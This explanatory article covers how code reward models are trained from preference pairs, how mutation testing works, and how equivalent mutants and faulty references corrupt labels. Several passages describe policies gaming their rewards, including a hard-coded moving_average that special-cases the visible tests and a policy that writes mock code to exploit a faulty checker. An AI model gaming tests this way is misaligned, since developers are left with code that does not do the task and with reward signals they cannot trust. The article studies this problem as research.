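# Bug injection and code mutation for training code reward models

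## How code reward models learn from pairs of programs

A code reward model scores how well a program answers a task, without running the program. AI developers use these scores to pick the best of several candidate programs and to train language models that write code. Each training example for the reward model contains a task and two programs, and the model learns to score the better program higher than the worse one. Bug injection creates the worse program by damaging one that works. Code mutation does this with fixed rules for small edits, such as replacing `<` with `<=`.

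### Reinforcement learning from tests

The reward for training a code-writing model usually comes from tests. The model being trained, called the policy, reads a task and writes several programs. A sandbox runs each program on the task's tests and returns a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. An update then makes the policy more likely to write the programs that passed and less likely to write the others.

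Many recent studies use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each program with the others that the policy wrote for the same task. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines the advantage of a program with reward r as (r − m)/s, where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Suppose a passing program earns 1, a failing one earns 0, and two out of eight pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each passing program gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, their rewards are equal and the task contributes nothing to that update.

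All of this assumes that the tests are right, but they can pass a wrong program (a false positive) or fail a correct one (a false negative). According to *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), false positives reinforce incorrect behaviour during training, and false negatives penalise correct behaviour.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, found many tests that reject correct fixes and many that accept wrong ones in SWE-Gym, a public collection of training tasks built from bug reports and feature requests on GitHub. One task was to add a deprecation warning to the pandas library. The request didn't specify the wording, but the test passed only if the warning contained the original developers' exact sentence. In one group of eight attempts, every program added a warning. The two that reproduced the sentence earned the reward, and four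 others failed only that test. Of the 2,001 tasks judged, 55% had a test that rejects correct fixes. Of 1,854 distinct patches that passed, 26.1% were wrong, counting only those the team could show were broken by running a counterexample. Language models made the judgements, which were supported by running code, and people checked a sample.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, found lower rates in two other training sets. Model reviewers classified 6.9% and 5.4% of the checked patches as wrong fixes that passed the tests. Part of the difference is probably because Rajan looked for patches that fail on a case the task describes, while the SWE-Gym audit looked for patches that break something else.

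A test so strict that nothing passes does little harm, because every program in the group gets 0 and the group contributes nothing to the update. False negatives do more harm on tasks that the policy solves some of the time. In SWE-Gym, such tasks supplied 19.5% of the groups that carried any learning signal, and in those groups the reward favoured programs that happened to match an unstated detail. When Zhang and colleagues trained on an audited set of the same size and difficulty, the policy scored 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points higher on two held-out benchmarks.

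The evidence on false positives is mixed. Egashira and colleagues introduced errors into the checker for an arithmetic task, where they could track the true answers throughout. Consistent false negatives mostly delayed learning, since the policy learned to answer in ways that avoided them, but consistent false positives could stop or reverse learning. When the checker wrongly rewarded any answer containing the word "Certainly", performance levelled off below its normal ceiling. When the rewarded word was "python", the policy began writing mock code followed by an arbitrary number, and its true accuracy fell almost to zero.

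Those were arithmetic problems with artificial errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports a preregistered comparison on real programming tasks, using false positives that a widely used test suite already accepts. One set of runs took its reward from the original tests, about three per task, and the other from roughly a hundred extra ones. After 400 steps the two differed by 0.20 percentage points on held-out tasks, although nearly half of the false positives rewarded in the main experiment were real bugs. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and they already produced the same wrong outputs before training. The SWE-Gym team likewise saw no detectable change after adding tests that catch a quarter of the false positives, though their benchmarks also accept false positives, which could have hidden an improvement. Ordinary gaps in a test suite may therefore do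 little harm, at least in short runs with small models. They are a greater concern when the policy learns to exploit them. Test gaming is any way of passing the tests without doing the task, such as special-casing, where the code checks for the known test inputs and returns the expected answers.

Visible tests are those that decide the reward or that the program's author can see, and hidden tests are extra tests that researchers keep back to check whether a program is actually correct. Adding tests to make up for bad ones introduces new errors. On one problem in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), generated tests cut the false-positive rate from 20.28% to 3.00%, but the share of verified correct solutions that passed also fell, from 100% to 80.52%.

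### Why score a program without running it

Most programming tasks have no good tests. *AceCoder* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest existing collection has about 25,000 problems, taken from competition websites. To produce more tests, *AceCoder* had one language model write around 20 per question and a stronger model write a program, then removed every test that the program failed. This method is cheap, but it discards correct tests along with bad ones whenever the program is wrong.

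*CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what such pipelines can miss. One synthetic problem in a public dataset allows inputs up to 30, but its tests stop at 9. An exponential-time solution passes every test but would be far too slow on the larger inputs.

Scoring code by running it also restricts which code a policy can practise on. Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) point out in *Themis* that tests need self-contained, runnable code, whereas most real-world code depends on other packages. Tests also measure little of a program's readability or security, which a learned model can at least try to score.

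Reward models can also rank candidate programs. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N programs and the reward model keeps the one with the highest score. With 64 candidates per problem, the 7-billion-parameter reward model of Zeng and colleagues raised the average score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 40.9 to 49.3. A perfect selector, which finds a correct program whenever one exists among the 64, would have reached 72.3. Tests can rank candidates too, but more slowly. Zhu and colleagues compared their reward model with a method that writes and runs eight tests per problem. The reward model took 0.31 seconds per question instead of 3.20, with comparable accuracy.

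A reward model's learned score can replace or supplement tests during reinforcement learning. In both cases, the quality of the comparisons used to train the model limits how good the score can be.

### The preference pair and its loss

A preference pair consists of two programs for one task, one marked chosen (better) and one marked rejected (worse). Write r(q, c) for the score that the reward model gives program c on task q. The quantity that matters is the gap between the two scores:

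Δ = r(q, chosen) − r(q, rejected)

The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns this gap into the probability that the chosen program is the better one:

P = σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all pairs:

L = −ln σ(Δ) = ln(1 + e^(−Δ))

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a general theory of deep learning, describes learning from pairs as logistic regression on score differences. Adding 5 to both scores doesn't change the loss, so a score of 8 is meaningful only relative to the score of another program for the same task.

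How strongly does a pair push on the model? Differentiating the loss with respect to the reward model's parameters gives

∇L = −(1 − σ(Δ)) · (∇r(q, chosen) − ∇r(q, rejected))

The factor 1 − σ(Δ) weights the pair by the probability that the model assigns to the wrong order.

| Gap Δ | Probability of the marked order | Loss | Weight in the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.047 | 3.049 | 0.953 |
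| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.047 |

When the model gives both programs the same score, the gap is 0 and the pair has a weight of one half. At a gap of 3, the weight is about 0.05. The trained CodeScaler model gives correct programs a mean score of 10.94 and incorrect ones 3.77. A pair with that gap, 7.17, has a weight of about 0.0008, so even thousands of such pairs would barely change the model.

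This is the argument for hard negatives, which are rejected programs that closely resemble a correct one. A model that scores programs by general appearance gives both nearly the same score, so the gap stays near 0 and the pair keeps its weight. In the gradient's other factor, the terms ∇r(q, chosen) and ∇r(q, rejected) largely cancel when the programs are almost identical. What remains comes from where the programs differ, which should direct learning to the defect. But if the model's internal representation barely reflects the difference, a hard negative can have a large weight and still produce a small update.

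Hard negatives carry a risk of wrong labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that labels may become noisy when the two items in a pair are too similar. The top row of the table shows how much a wrong label can affect training. Suppose the model correctly prefers one program by 3 points, but the other is marked as chosen. The gap is then −3 and the pair's weight is 0.953, twenty times the weight of a correctly labeled pair with a gap of 3. As the model gets better at telling the two programs apart, the weight on the wrong label increases.

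### Sampled failures

Most rejected programs in current training sets are a model's failed attempts to solve the task. Zeng and colleagues sampled 16 programs per question and paired them by the share of tests passed. The chosen program had to pass more than 80% of the tests, and the rejected one's pass rate had to be more than 40 percentage points lower. They excluded programs that passed no tests, because many of those had failed over a small syntax error or a missing package. This produced about 300,000 pairs.

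CodeScaler labels programs more strictly, as chosen only if they pass every test and as rejected if they fail any. Zhu and colleagues collected the programs while training an 8-billion-parameter policy with GRPO for 250 steps, sampling eight programs per problem. The training set was 24,000 competition-style problems whose tests had been checked against official solutions. A policy in training writes programs of very mixed quality, which made them useful for building pairs. Discarding the programs from the first 100 steps left 52,574 pairs. When the team instead counted a program as chosen once it passed 70% of the tests, the reward model was slightly worse at picking the best of eight candidates (42.41 against 42.88 on average). They attribute the drop to undetected errors in partly correct programs that were labeled as chosen.

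They also added another kind of rejected program to these pairs, code that a model had written for a different problem, so that a policy could not earn a high score with competent but irrelevant code. They did this for about 30% of the samples. On a held-out set that included such code, the area under the ROC curve (a measure of ranking, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) rose from 0.911 to 0.990. Raising the share to 50% left it at 0.990. These negatives are easy, so the model soon learns little more from them. Even the version trained without them scored correct programs 15.42 points above the irrelevant ones on average, a gap at which the gradient weight is about two ten-millionths.

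The finished reward model scores a randomly drawn correct program above an incorrect one 87.9% of the time. Among the programs that scored highest in their group, the incorrect ones were 28% longer than the correct ones and contained 37% more algorithmic keywords. One task was to count the swaps needed to move all black balls to the right. A correct solution of 278 characters scored 3.9, while a wrong one of 661 characters, which moves the balls to the left, scored 7.5. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the model partly uses length and keyword density as signs of quality.

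In sampled pairs, a policy writes the two programs separately, so they usually differ in length, structure and naming, and often in the whole algorithm, as well as in correctness. A reward model can learn to rely on these other differences instead of the error. The tests show only which program failed, and that program may contain several errors. Developers can't choose which errors the policy makes, so one who wants the reward model to notice a missing check for an empty list can only hope that some of the sampled programs have that bug.

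Rare errors hardly ever appear in the samples. If a policy makes a certain mistake in one program out of a thousand, eight samples have about a 0.8% chance of containing it. The tests then have to catch it. If they miss it, the program passes and the recipe marks it as chosen. Programs that successfully game the labelling tests also enter the data as examples of good work.

In bug injection, a developer makes one deliberate change to a working program, for example turning `range(n)` into `range(n - 1)` so that a loop stops one item early. The developer marks the original as chosen and the edited copy as rejected, and decides which errors appear and how often, including errors that a policy seldom makes. Length, style and algorithm stay almost the same across the pair, so if the edit really broke the program, the reward model has only the defect to learn from.

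## Mutants in software testing and the assumptions behind them

Since the 1970s, software testers have deliberately added faults to working programs to find out how good their tests are. A correct program can pass a test suite that checks almost nothing, so mutation testing makes many slightly altered copies of the program and counts how many the tests catch. Bug injection uses the same kind of edits, but mutation testing relies on two assumptions about programmers and their mistakes, and neither necessarily holds when training a reward model.

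### How mutation testing works

Mutation testing starts with a program that passes its whole test suite. A tool applies a mutation operator, a rule for one kind of small edit, at each place in the code where the rule fits. Each edit produces a separate copy of the program, called a mutant, and the tool runs the tests on it. The tests kill a mutant if at least one of them fails; otherwise, the mutant survives. The mutation score is the percentage of mutants that the tests kill. Developers then look through the survivors and write new tests to kill them.

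Take a short function that returns the mean of each window of k consecutive numbers in a list:

```python
def moving_average(xs, k):
    if k < 1 or k > len(xs):
        return []
    out = []
    for i in range(len(xs) - k + 1):
        out.append(sum(xs[i:i + k]) / k)
    return out
```

The `if` statement returns an empty list when k is below 1 or greater than the length of the list. The function's one visible test checks that `[1, 2, 3, 4]` with k = 2 gives `[1.5, 2.5, 3.5]`.

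Mutant A drops the `+ 1` from the loop bound, so the loop stops one window early. It returns `[1.5, 2.5]`, and the test kills it.

Mutant B deletes `k < 1 or`, the guard's lower-bound check. It passes the test, but at k = 0 it divides by zero and crashes. At k = −1 it returns six meaningless numbers for the same list without crashing.

Mutant C deletes `or k > len(xs)`, the guard's upper-bound check. It also passes the test, and no other test could kill it, because when k is larger than `len(xs)` there are no windows to loop over and the function returns an empty list anyway. Testers call this an equivalent mutant.

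A test kills a mutant only if it runs the edited code, the edit changes what the program computes, and the change shows up in an output that the test checks. The visible test runs mutant B's guard, but with k = 2 the condition is false with or without the deleted half, so the edit has no effect. Coverage, the share of statements that the tests execute, does not reveal this problem. A second test with k = 5 would execute the one remaining statement, `return []`, and bring coverage to 100%, but mutant B would still survive.

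Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, used four families of operators that are common in research on mutation testing. They replace constants, replace operators, modify branch conditions and delete statements. All four apply to `moving_average`:

| Family | Edit | Output on the visible test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a constant | `+ 1` becomes `+ 0` (mutant A) | `[1.5, 2.5]` | killed |
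| Replace an operator | `/ k` becomes `* k` | `[6, 10, 14]` | killed |
| Replace an operator | `k < 1` becomes `k <= 1` | `[1.5, 2.5, 3.5]` | survives |
| Modify a branch condition | delete `k < 1 or` (mutant B) | `[1.5, 2.5, 3.5]` | survives |
| Modify a branch condition | delete `or k > len(xs)` (mutant C) | `[1.5, 2.5, 3.5]` | survives |
| Delete a statement | `pass` in place of the `out.append` line | `[]` | killed |

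The visible test kills three of these six mutants, a mutation score of 50%. A test with k = 0 would kill mutant B. One with k = 1 would kill the `k <= 1` mutant, which returns an empty list where the original returns four numbers. Adding both tests would raise the score to five out of six, with only mutant C surviving.

### Nearly correct programs and coupled faults

A high mutation score is useful only if tests that kill mutants also catch the bugs programmers really make. Mutation testing relies on two assumptions to link mutants to those bugs.

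The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers write correct or nearly correct programs. *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) proposed mutation testing on this basis, stating that programmers "create programs that are close to being correct". *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (Stein, Herbold and colleagues, 2021) points out that the 1978 paper offered no proof of the hypothesis.

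Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) state the hypothesis exactly in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*. Let P be the program, f the function it should compute, and Φ a set of programs close to P. The hypothesis is that either P or some program in Φ computes f.

Testing then means ruling out the programs in Φ. Suppose that P gives the right output on every test input, and that each Q in Φ either computes the same function as P or gives a different output from P on at least one test input. Then P must be correct. If it weren't, some Q in Φ would compute f and would therefore differ from P on some test input. But P and Q both give the right output on every test input, so they can't differ. A finite set of tests can't normally prove a program correct, and it does so here only because the hypothesis guarantees that Φ contains a correct program.

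In practice, Φ is far too large to check because it includes programs with several edits at once. Testers can work with only the single-edit mutants if they assume the coupling effect. DeMillo and colleagues wrote that tests that uncover simple errors are also effective in uncovering "much more complex errors". A stricter version is that if tests distinguish a correct program from every version with only a simple error, they are sensitive enough to expose more complex errors too.

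*Hints on Test Data Selection* treats the coupling effect as an empirical principle, with no hope of a general proof. Its main evidence came from experiments on Fortran programs, in which the tests also killed a selection of more than 22,000 mutants with several edits each. In 1992 Offutt investigated the effect for a specific class of faults, and all the results supported it.

Budd and colleagues proved the effect for one narrow kind of program, the decision table, which lists combinations of yes/no conditions and the actions to take for each. Each mutant changes a "don't care" entry to yes or no. A table with n conditions and m rules has at most 2nm such mutants, and each needs at most one test to kill it. With 20 conditions and 10 rules, 400 tests are enough to rule out every other table in Φ, although there are 2^20, or about a million, possible inputs. The proof requires each rule to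 have a distinct set of actions. When two rules share the same actions, the effect can fail. Budd and colleagues give an example of two tables that agree on eight inputs but differ on a ninth, even though those eight inputs kill every mutant of one of the tables.

The evidence on the competent programmer assumption is more mixed. Stein and colleagues describe two early studies of single projects. One classed about 20% of bugs as simple, and the other about 85%. Gopinath, Jensen and Groce, in *Mutations*, looked at bug fixes in more than 4,000 open-source projects in four languages. A typical fault involved three or four tokens (the smallest units of code, such as a name or a plus sign) and seldom matched a traditional mutation operator.

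Stein and colleagues object that this reads the hypothesis too strictly, since a program that needs two or three small edits is still nearly correct. They also argue that counting tokens exaggerates the distance, because one mutation can change several tokens and bug fixes often include unrelated edits. Their method parses the fixed and buggy versions of a file into syntax trees and searches for a chain of mutations that turns the first into the second. After trying this on 397 bugs from five Java projects, they concluded that the hypothesis seems to be true, but that the usual operators can't reliably reproduce real bugs. The operators mainly lacked a way to add method calls and blocks of code.

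### The test on 357 real faults

Just and colleagues asked whether a test suite that kills more mutants also catches more real faults. Andrews (2005) had already reported that mutants resemble real faults, but only one of the eight programs in that study contained real faults.

The study began with 1,179 code changes that developers of five open-source Java programs had marked as bug fixes. The researchers kept the 357 faults that a test could reproduce and that they could separate from unrelated edits. For each fault, they recreated the moment when a developer finds the bug and adds a test for it. This gave 480 pairs of developer-written test suites. The suites in each pair differ by one test, and only one of them catches the fault. If mutants can stand in for real faults, that suite should kill more mutants.

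It did so in 362 of the 480 pairs. Of the real faults, 73% were coupled to at least one mutant, meaning that a test that exposed the fault also killed a mutant that had previously survived. Mutants made by replacing a comparison or logical operator, or by deleting a statement, were coupled to real faults more often than other mutants.

Part of this effect comes from coverage, because a test that runs new code will kill some mutants there even if it is a poor test. The mutation score rose in 94% of pairs when the added test increased coverage, but in 59% when coverage stayed the same. In those pairs, the added test killed only two more mutants on average. A real fault is therefore often linked to only one to three of the hundreds or thousands of mutants that a tool produces.

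A second experiment used 35,141 test suites from three test generators. For each fault, Just and colleagues compared the suites that caught it with those that missed it, counting only mutants in code that both suites executed. For 182 of the 194 faults that allowed this comparison, the suites that caught the fault had significantly higher mutation scores. The mutation score also predicted fault detection better than coverage did in four of the five programs.

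This comparison controlled for coverage but not for the number of tests, and the average size of the generated suites ranged from 21 tests to almost 48,000. Larger suites tend to catch more faults of every kind. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) later proposed a method for comparing testing criteria that accounts for test set size. Requiring each fault to be reproducible and separable may also have favoured simple faults.

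The 95 faults with no coupled mutant are the most relevant to bug injection. Just and colleagues examined each by hand. For 25 of them, a stronger version of an existing operator would have been enough, such as one that also deletes `return` and `break` statements. Another 7 needed a new operator, such as one that removes a call that cleans up a string. For the remaining 63, or 17% of all faults, no suitable operator exists. In 37 of these, the programmer had used a wrong algorithm, and the fix modified or rewrote it. In 7, the program contained extra code, and the fix deleted it. One of these was in Google's Closure Compiler, where the entire fix removed a branch that returned early in one special case.

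Better mutation operators are one response to these gaps, and *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) describes growing interest in having language models write the mutants. But a small edit to a working program never produces a different algorithm.

### When mutants train a reward model

In mutation testing, the developer assumes that the original is right and the mutant is wrong, and measures the tests by whether they detect the difference. In bug injection, the developer wants to improve a reward model instead, and relies on the tests to show that the mutant is worse than the original.

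This changes which mutants are useful. A tester learns little from mutant A, because its failure only confirms that the test works, while mutant B exposes a gap. Someone building preference pairs can use mutant A as a rejected program immediately. Mutant B is also a real bug, and probably a more valuable example, since a policy could easily omit the check for k = 0. But the visible test can't distinguish it from mutant C, which does nothing wrong. A developer who marks every survivor as rejected therefore mislabels C, and one who discards every survivor loses B.

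Discarding surviving mutants is the safer choice for the labels, but it restricts the data to bugs that the existing tests already catch. This data is still useful because a reward model can apply what it learned to tasks that have no tests. However, the model can't make up for weak tests in the training set. If no test there tries an empty list or a zero, mutants that fail only on those inputs will never appear among the rejected programs.

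Developers can partly fix this with mutation testing, by computing a test suite's mutation score before using it to label anything and adding tests until the suite kills most of the mutants. In `moving_average`, adding a test with k = 0 turns mutant B into a usable rejected program. The added tests also improve the labels on sampled failures, which often have complex errors. This relies on the coupling effect, as ordinary testing does, because the tests were built to catch simple errors. Given the 73% that Just and colleagues measured, this should work for most faults but not all, although the faults they studied came from human programmers.

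Equivalent mutants, however, do more harm in training than in comparisons of test suites. Just and colleagues could leave them in because any two test suites they compared were run on the same ones. In a preference dataset, each equivalent mutant is paired with code that is no more or less correct, yet the reward model still learns to prefer one of the two.

### Whether a policy writes nearly correct programs

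The competent programmer hypothesis matters when the trained reward model scores programs that a policy wrote. If those programs are nearly correct, as the mutants are, then the mutants are good training data for judging them. Building a pair doesn't require the hypothesis, because the developer chooses a correct original and makes only a small edit, so the mutant is nearly correct.

The hypothesis could well hold for honest mistakes. Failed attempts often look nothing like the reference solution, but they can still satisfy the hypothesis, which only requires a program to be close to some correct program. For example, a policy might implement an unusual algorithm correctly except for one boundary. The program's text would be very different from the reference, but a single edit would make it work.

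Test gaming is different. Budd and colleagues exclude what they call pathological programs from their argument, meaning those that didn't come from a competent programmer with a good understanding of the task. They had no reason to add that the programmer must also be trying to do the task. A policy that earns its reward from tests could understand the task perfectly well and still write something else. Suppose the developer of `moving_average` adds the tests for k = 0 and k = 1 and makes them visible too. This program passes all three:

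```python
def moving_average(xs, k):
    if xs == [1, 2, 3, 4] and k == 2:
        return [1.5, 2.5, 3.5]
    if xs == [1, 2, 3, 4] and k == 1:
        return [1.0, 2.0, 3.0, 4.0]
    return []
```

It handles k = 0 correctly, which mutant B does not. But it computes no averages, and no small edit would fix that because the loop is missing. So the correct program isn't in Φ, the set of programs close to this one, and ruling out everything in Φ no longer shows that the program is right.

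A policy can therefore reasonably be described as "nearly correct" when solving the task is the easiest way to earn the reward. The description no longer fits when the task is hard, the tests are predictable, and special-casing them is easier than solving the task. The same policy may solve some tasks and special-case the tests on others, and reinforcement learning strengthens whichever behavior passes the tests.

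The coupling effect also fails here, for the related reason that it concerns faults programmers make without regard to the tests. The three visible tests kill every mutant in the table except the equivalent one, but the special-cased program passes them because its author wrote it to fit them. Adding visible tests doesn't solve the problem in principle, since a program can store the answers to any finite list of tests. Hidden tests help because a program can't store answers to tests its author doesn't know. For example, a hidden test with the list `[5, 7]` and k = 2 would catch the program above, which returns an empty list instead of `[6.0]`.

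The evidence for the coupling effect comes from running programs, so it doesn't show that a reward model that has learned to spot simple bugs will also spot complex ones. A test that requires three numbers will fail any program that returns two, whether the cause is a missing `+ 1` or a completely wrong algorithm. A reward model only reads the code, where those two errors look nothing alike, so learning to detect the first may not help it detect the second. Only experiments on trained models can show whether it does.

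The special-cased program is also a poor match for the mutants themselves, because standard operators mostly delete or replace existing code and a program that games its tests needs added code. The special-cased program has a wrong algorithm and branches that a correct version wouldn't contain. These are the two largest groups among the 63 faults for which Just and colleagues found no suitable operator. Stein and colleagues also found that the usual operators don't add blocks of code, though the two studies aren't independent because they share much of their bug data.

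## When a mutated program deserves to be labelled worse

A developer who marks a mutant as rejected is claiming that it is worse than the original. The edit alone doesn't prove this, because some edits leave the program's behaviour unchanged and a few repair an existing bug. The strongest proof is an input that the task allows, for which the original gives the right output and the mutant does not.

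### Equivalent mutants

*Using Constraints for Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2012) defines an equivalent mutant as one that behaves exactly like the original program. Mutant C of `moving_average`, which lacks the check `k > len(xs)`, is equivalent if k is a whole number, because the loop is already empty when k exceeds the length. For a list of four numbers and k = 4.5, the original returns an empty list, but mutant C crashes because `range` doesn't accept fractions. Most readers of the task would say that a window of 4.5 numbers makes no sense, in which case the crash doesn't count against the mutant. Equivalence depends on which inputs the task permits, and short task descriptions often leave that vague.

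The argument for mutant C is short, but no general procedure can determine, for every mutant, whether it is equivalent to the original. For any program P, we can write a function that runs P and then returns 0, and mutate it to return 1 instead. The two versions return different values if P eventually stops, but are equivalent if P runs forever, because neither returns anything. A procedure that could always detect equivalence could therefore determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this.

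One failing input proves that a mutant isn't equivalent to the original program, but no number of passed tests proves that it is. *Cerebro* (2021), a study of how to select useful mutants, notes that a tester may never learn whether a mutant that passes every test is equivalent or just "stubborn", meaning killable by a test that nobody has found. Human judgement doesn't fully solve this, since the study cites early research in which people misjudged about 20% of mutants.

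Equivalent mutants are common enough to matter. Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, cite estimates from 4% to 39% of all mutants. For mutants made by fixed rules, Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, put the typical rate at 10% to 15%. Their own system uses a language model to write mutants, and a quarter of those that compiled and passed the existing tests were identical to the original code. The team also checked by hand 381 passing mutants whose text differed from the original, and 36% were equivalent. This rate isn't directly comparable with the 10% to 15%, because the tests had already removed the mutants that were easiest to kill.

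In 93 of the 381, the language model had only added a comment, such as "Introduce a bug by not checking if the user is inactivated". A reward model trained on that pair could learn only to give lower scores to code with comments about bugs. Stripping the comments and comparing the remaining text removes these cases with little computation. With that step added, Meta's language-model detector found 96% of the equivalent mutants, up from 47% without preprocessing, and 95% of those it flagged were equivalent. Foster and colleagues attribute the improvement to most of the cases being obvious, not to the detector being especially good at judging equivalence.

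Rule-made mutants don't come with such comments. Shu and colleagues tested detectors on 1,650 Java mutants, of which 249 were equivalent. One of the best detectors combined a language model, CodeT5+, with a small trained classifier. Its reported averages correspond to finding 128 of the 249 without flagging any real bug as equivalent. Fine-tuning an entire model gave higher scores. Any of these detectors may do worse on new code, because the training and test mutants came from the same 19 programs. A detector that raises no false alarms is safe to use on a preference dataset, but the CodeT5+ one would have left 121 equivalent mutants marked as rejected.

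### The test-failure filter

Developers can avoid having to judge whether a mutant is equivalent to the original by keeping it only if it fails a test that the original passes. An equivalent mutant can't fail such a test, as long as the tests give the same result on every run and neither program is close to the time limit.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, applied this filter to MBPP, a collection of 974 short Python tasks with reference solutions. They changed each reference solution in one place, for example by swapping an operator, shifting a constant or index by one, or dropping a condition. They kept a mutant only if it failed at least one hidden test and the reference passed all of them. This left 7,358 bugs across 726 problems. One mutant replaces `n - 1` with `n - 2` in `a + (n - 1) * d`, the reference formula for the n-th term of an arithmetic progression. For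 a = 1, n = 5 and d = 2, the reference returns 9 and the mutant returns 7.

Bottman and Oblomkov used these programs to train models that read a single program and call it correct or buggy, giving a counterexample if it's buggy. Their fine-tuning data contained 514 buggy programs and 545 correct ones. They added the correct programs so that the model wouldn't learn to call everything buggy. That happened in a later reinforcement learning run on buggy programs alone. By step 30, the model was calling every held-out buggy program buggy, but it was also calling every correct program buggy.

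If every pair in a preference dataset comes from mutation, the edited program is always the worse one, so a reward model can lower its loss by giving a low score to anything that looks edited. Giving every program a low score wouldn't work, because each pair also contains a correct program. The MBPP set has about ten mutants per problem, so pairing each with its original would show the model the same chosen program about ten times, and the model might learn to recognise that program instead of the defects.

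### Two kinds of wrong label

Marking an equivalent mutant as rejected makes the problem with edited code worse. If a mutant has a real bug, the reward model can lower its loss by finding the bug, but if the mutant is equivalent, the model can only learn what the edit looks like. From mutant C, it would learn that leaving out a redundant check is bad. These errors don't cancel out, because the original is always the chosen program. They are also hard to notice, because a held-out set made in the same way contains the same errors, so a model that marks down edited code will score well on it.

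A developer who has proved that a mutant is equivalent can use it as the chosen program in a pair. Mutant C, for example, is correct but shows signs of editing, so it can be paired with mutant A. Such pairs penalise a model that relies only on signs of editing.

A faulty original can cause a different error, in which the correct program is labelled worse. Suppose the dataset's version of `moving_average` lacked the `+ 1` and the developer had recorded the expected outputs by running it. The test on `[1, 2, 3, 4]` with k = 2 would then expect `[1.5, 2.5]`. A mutation that raised the loop bound by one would repair the function, which would then return all three averages and fail the test. The filter would keep this mutant, and the reward model would learn to prefer the broken original.

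Some widely used collections contain faulty reference solutions. In HumanEval, another set of short Python tasks, 11% of the reference solutions were wrong, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic checking. The figure comes from a 2023 study by Liu and colleagues.

The loss function determines how much harm reversed labels do. Take a group of pairs that the model can't tell apart, so that it gives the same score gap Δ to all of them, and let e be the share with reversed labels. The average loss over the group is

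L(Δ) = −(1 − e) · ln σ(Δ) − e · ln σ(−Δ)

Its derivative with respect to Δ is σ(Δ) − (1 − e). Setting this to zero gives σ(Δ) = 1 − e, so the best gap is

Δ* = ln((1 − e) / e)

The best gap is 2.2 with 10% of the labels reversed and 4.6 with 1% reversed. If the gap grows beyond its best value, the few reversed pairs pull it down more strongly than the correct pairs push it up, because each reversed pair has a far larger weight in the gradient. The model still ranks the better program higher as long as fewer than half of the labels are reversed, though by a smaller margin. When exactly half are reversed, the best gap is zero, and when more than half are, the model learns to prefer the worse program.

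The share of reversed labels matters within each group of tasks, rather than across the whole dataset. Suppose only 1% of all labels are reversed, but nearly all of them come from tasks on date arithmetic, where the references mishandle leap years. More than half the labels on those tasks could then be reversed, and a model that can recognise such tasks would learn the wrong preference on them while looking accurate overall.

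Equivalent mutants have no such limit. Their labels all favour the unedited program, so e is 0 for a model that only detects signs of editing, and the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. The test-failure filter removes this error, but not the error from faulty originals. For those, the developer needs tests whose expected outputs don't come from the program being mutated.

### How often weak tests accept wrong code

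Many tasks have no reference solution, so the developer mutates a model-written program that passed the available tests. Several studies have measured how often such programs are wrong despite passing the tests.

On MBPP, Zhang sampled programs from a 1.5-billion-parameter model before any reinforcement learning and ran them on both the original tests and the much larger extra suite. Of the programs that passed the original tests, 15.30% failed the extra ones, or 13.71% after excluding known faults in the tests. Gupta and Joshi report that Liu and colleagues made HumanEval's test suite 80 times larger, which lowered the measured success of language models by up to 19.3% to 28.9%.

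For larger programs, most of the evidence comes from SWE-bench, where a model has to fix a reported problem in a real Python project. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 such tasks that people had checked. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before (19.78%), and the top system's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) gives a lower estimate of 11.0%, based on inspecting patches by hand. Rajan's audit, as Gupta and Joshi summarise it, measured how many tasks can be exploited rather than how many ordinary solutions are wrong. For 28.5% of sampled tasks, an automated attacker that could try repeatedly found a known-wrong patch that passed.

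One task from Yu and colleagues shows how such a gap arises. The task was to change how the Django web framework passes a database password to another program. The password has to be a string, so the developers' fix converts it first. The original test used only the password "secret", which is already a string, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

Failing a stronger test suite doesn't prove that a program is wrong, however. Zhang audited 2,821 programs and found that nearly half of the rewarded false positives were real bugs. The first written rules had classed 68.84% as wrong, but the share fell as the audit identified more cases where the fault lay elsewhere, such as in a test that rejected correct code or used an input the task didn't allow. The SWE-bench figure also relies on corrected tests. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), Yu and colleagues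 inspected all 500 tasks before their main evaluation, found 53 with new tests tied to details of the reference patch, and revised or removed those tests.

Roughly one in ten programs that pass their tests may be wrong, and sometimes the share is higher. The share of reversed labels should be much smaller, because most edits to a wrong program don't repair it. More often, both programs are wrong and the mutant has one more bug. The label is still right, but training on it teaches the reward model to accept the bug in the chosen program.

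### What visible and hidden tests say about a mutant

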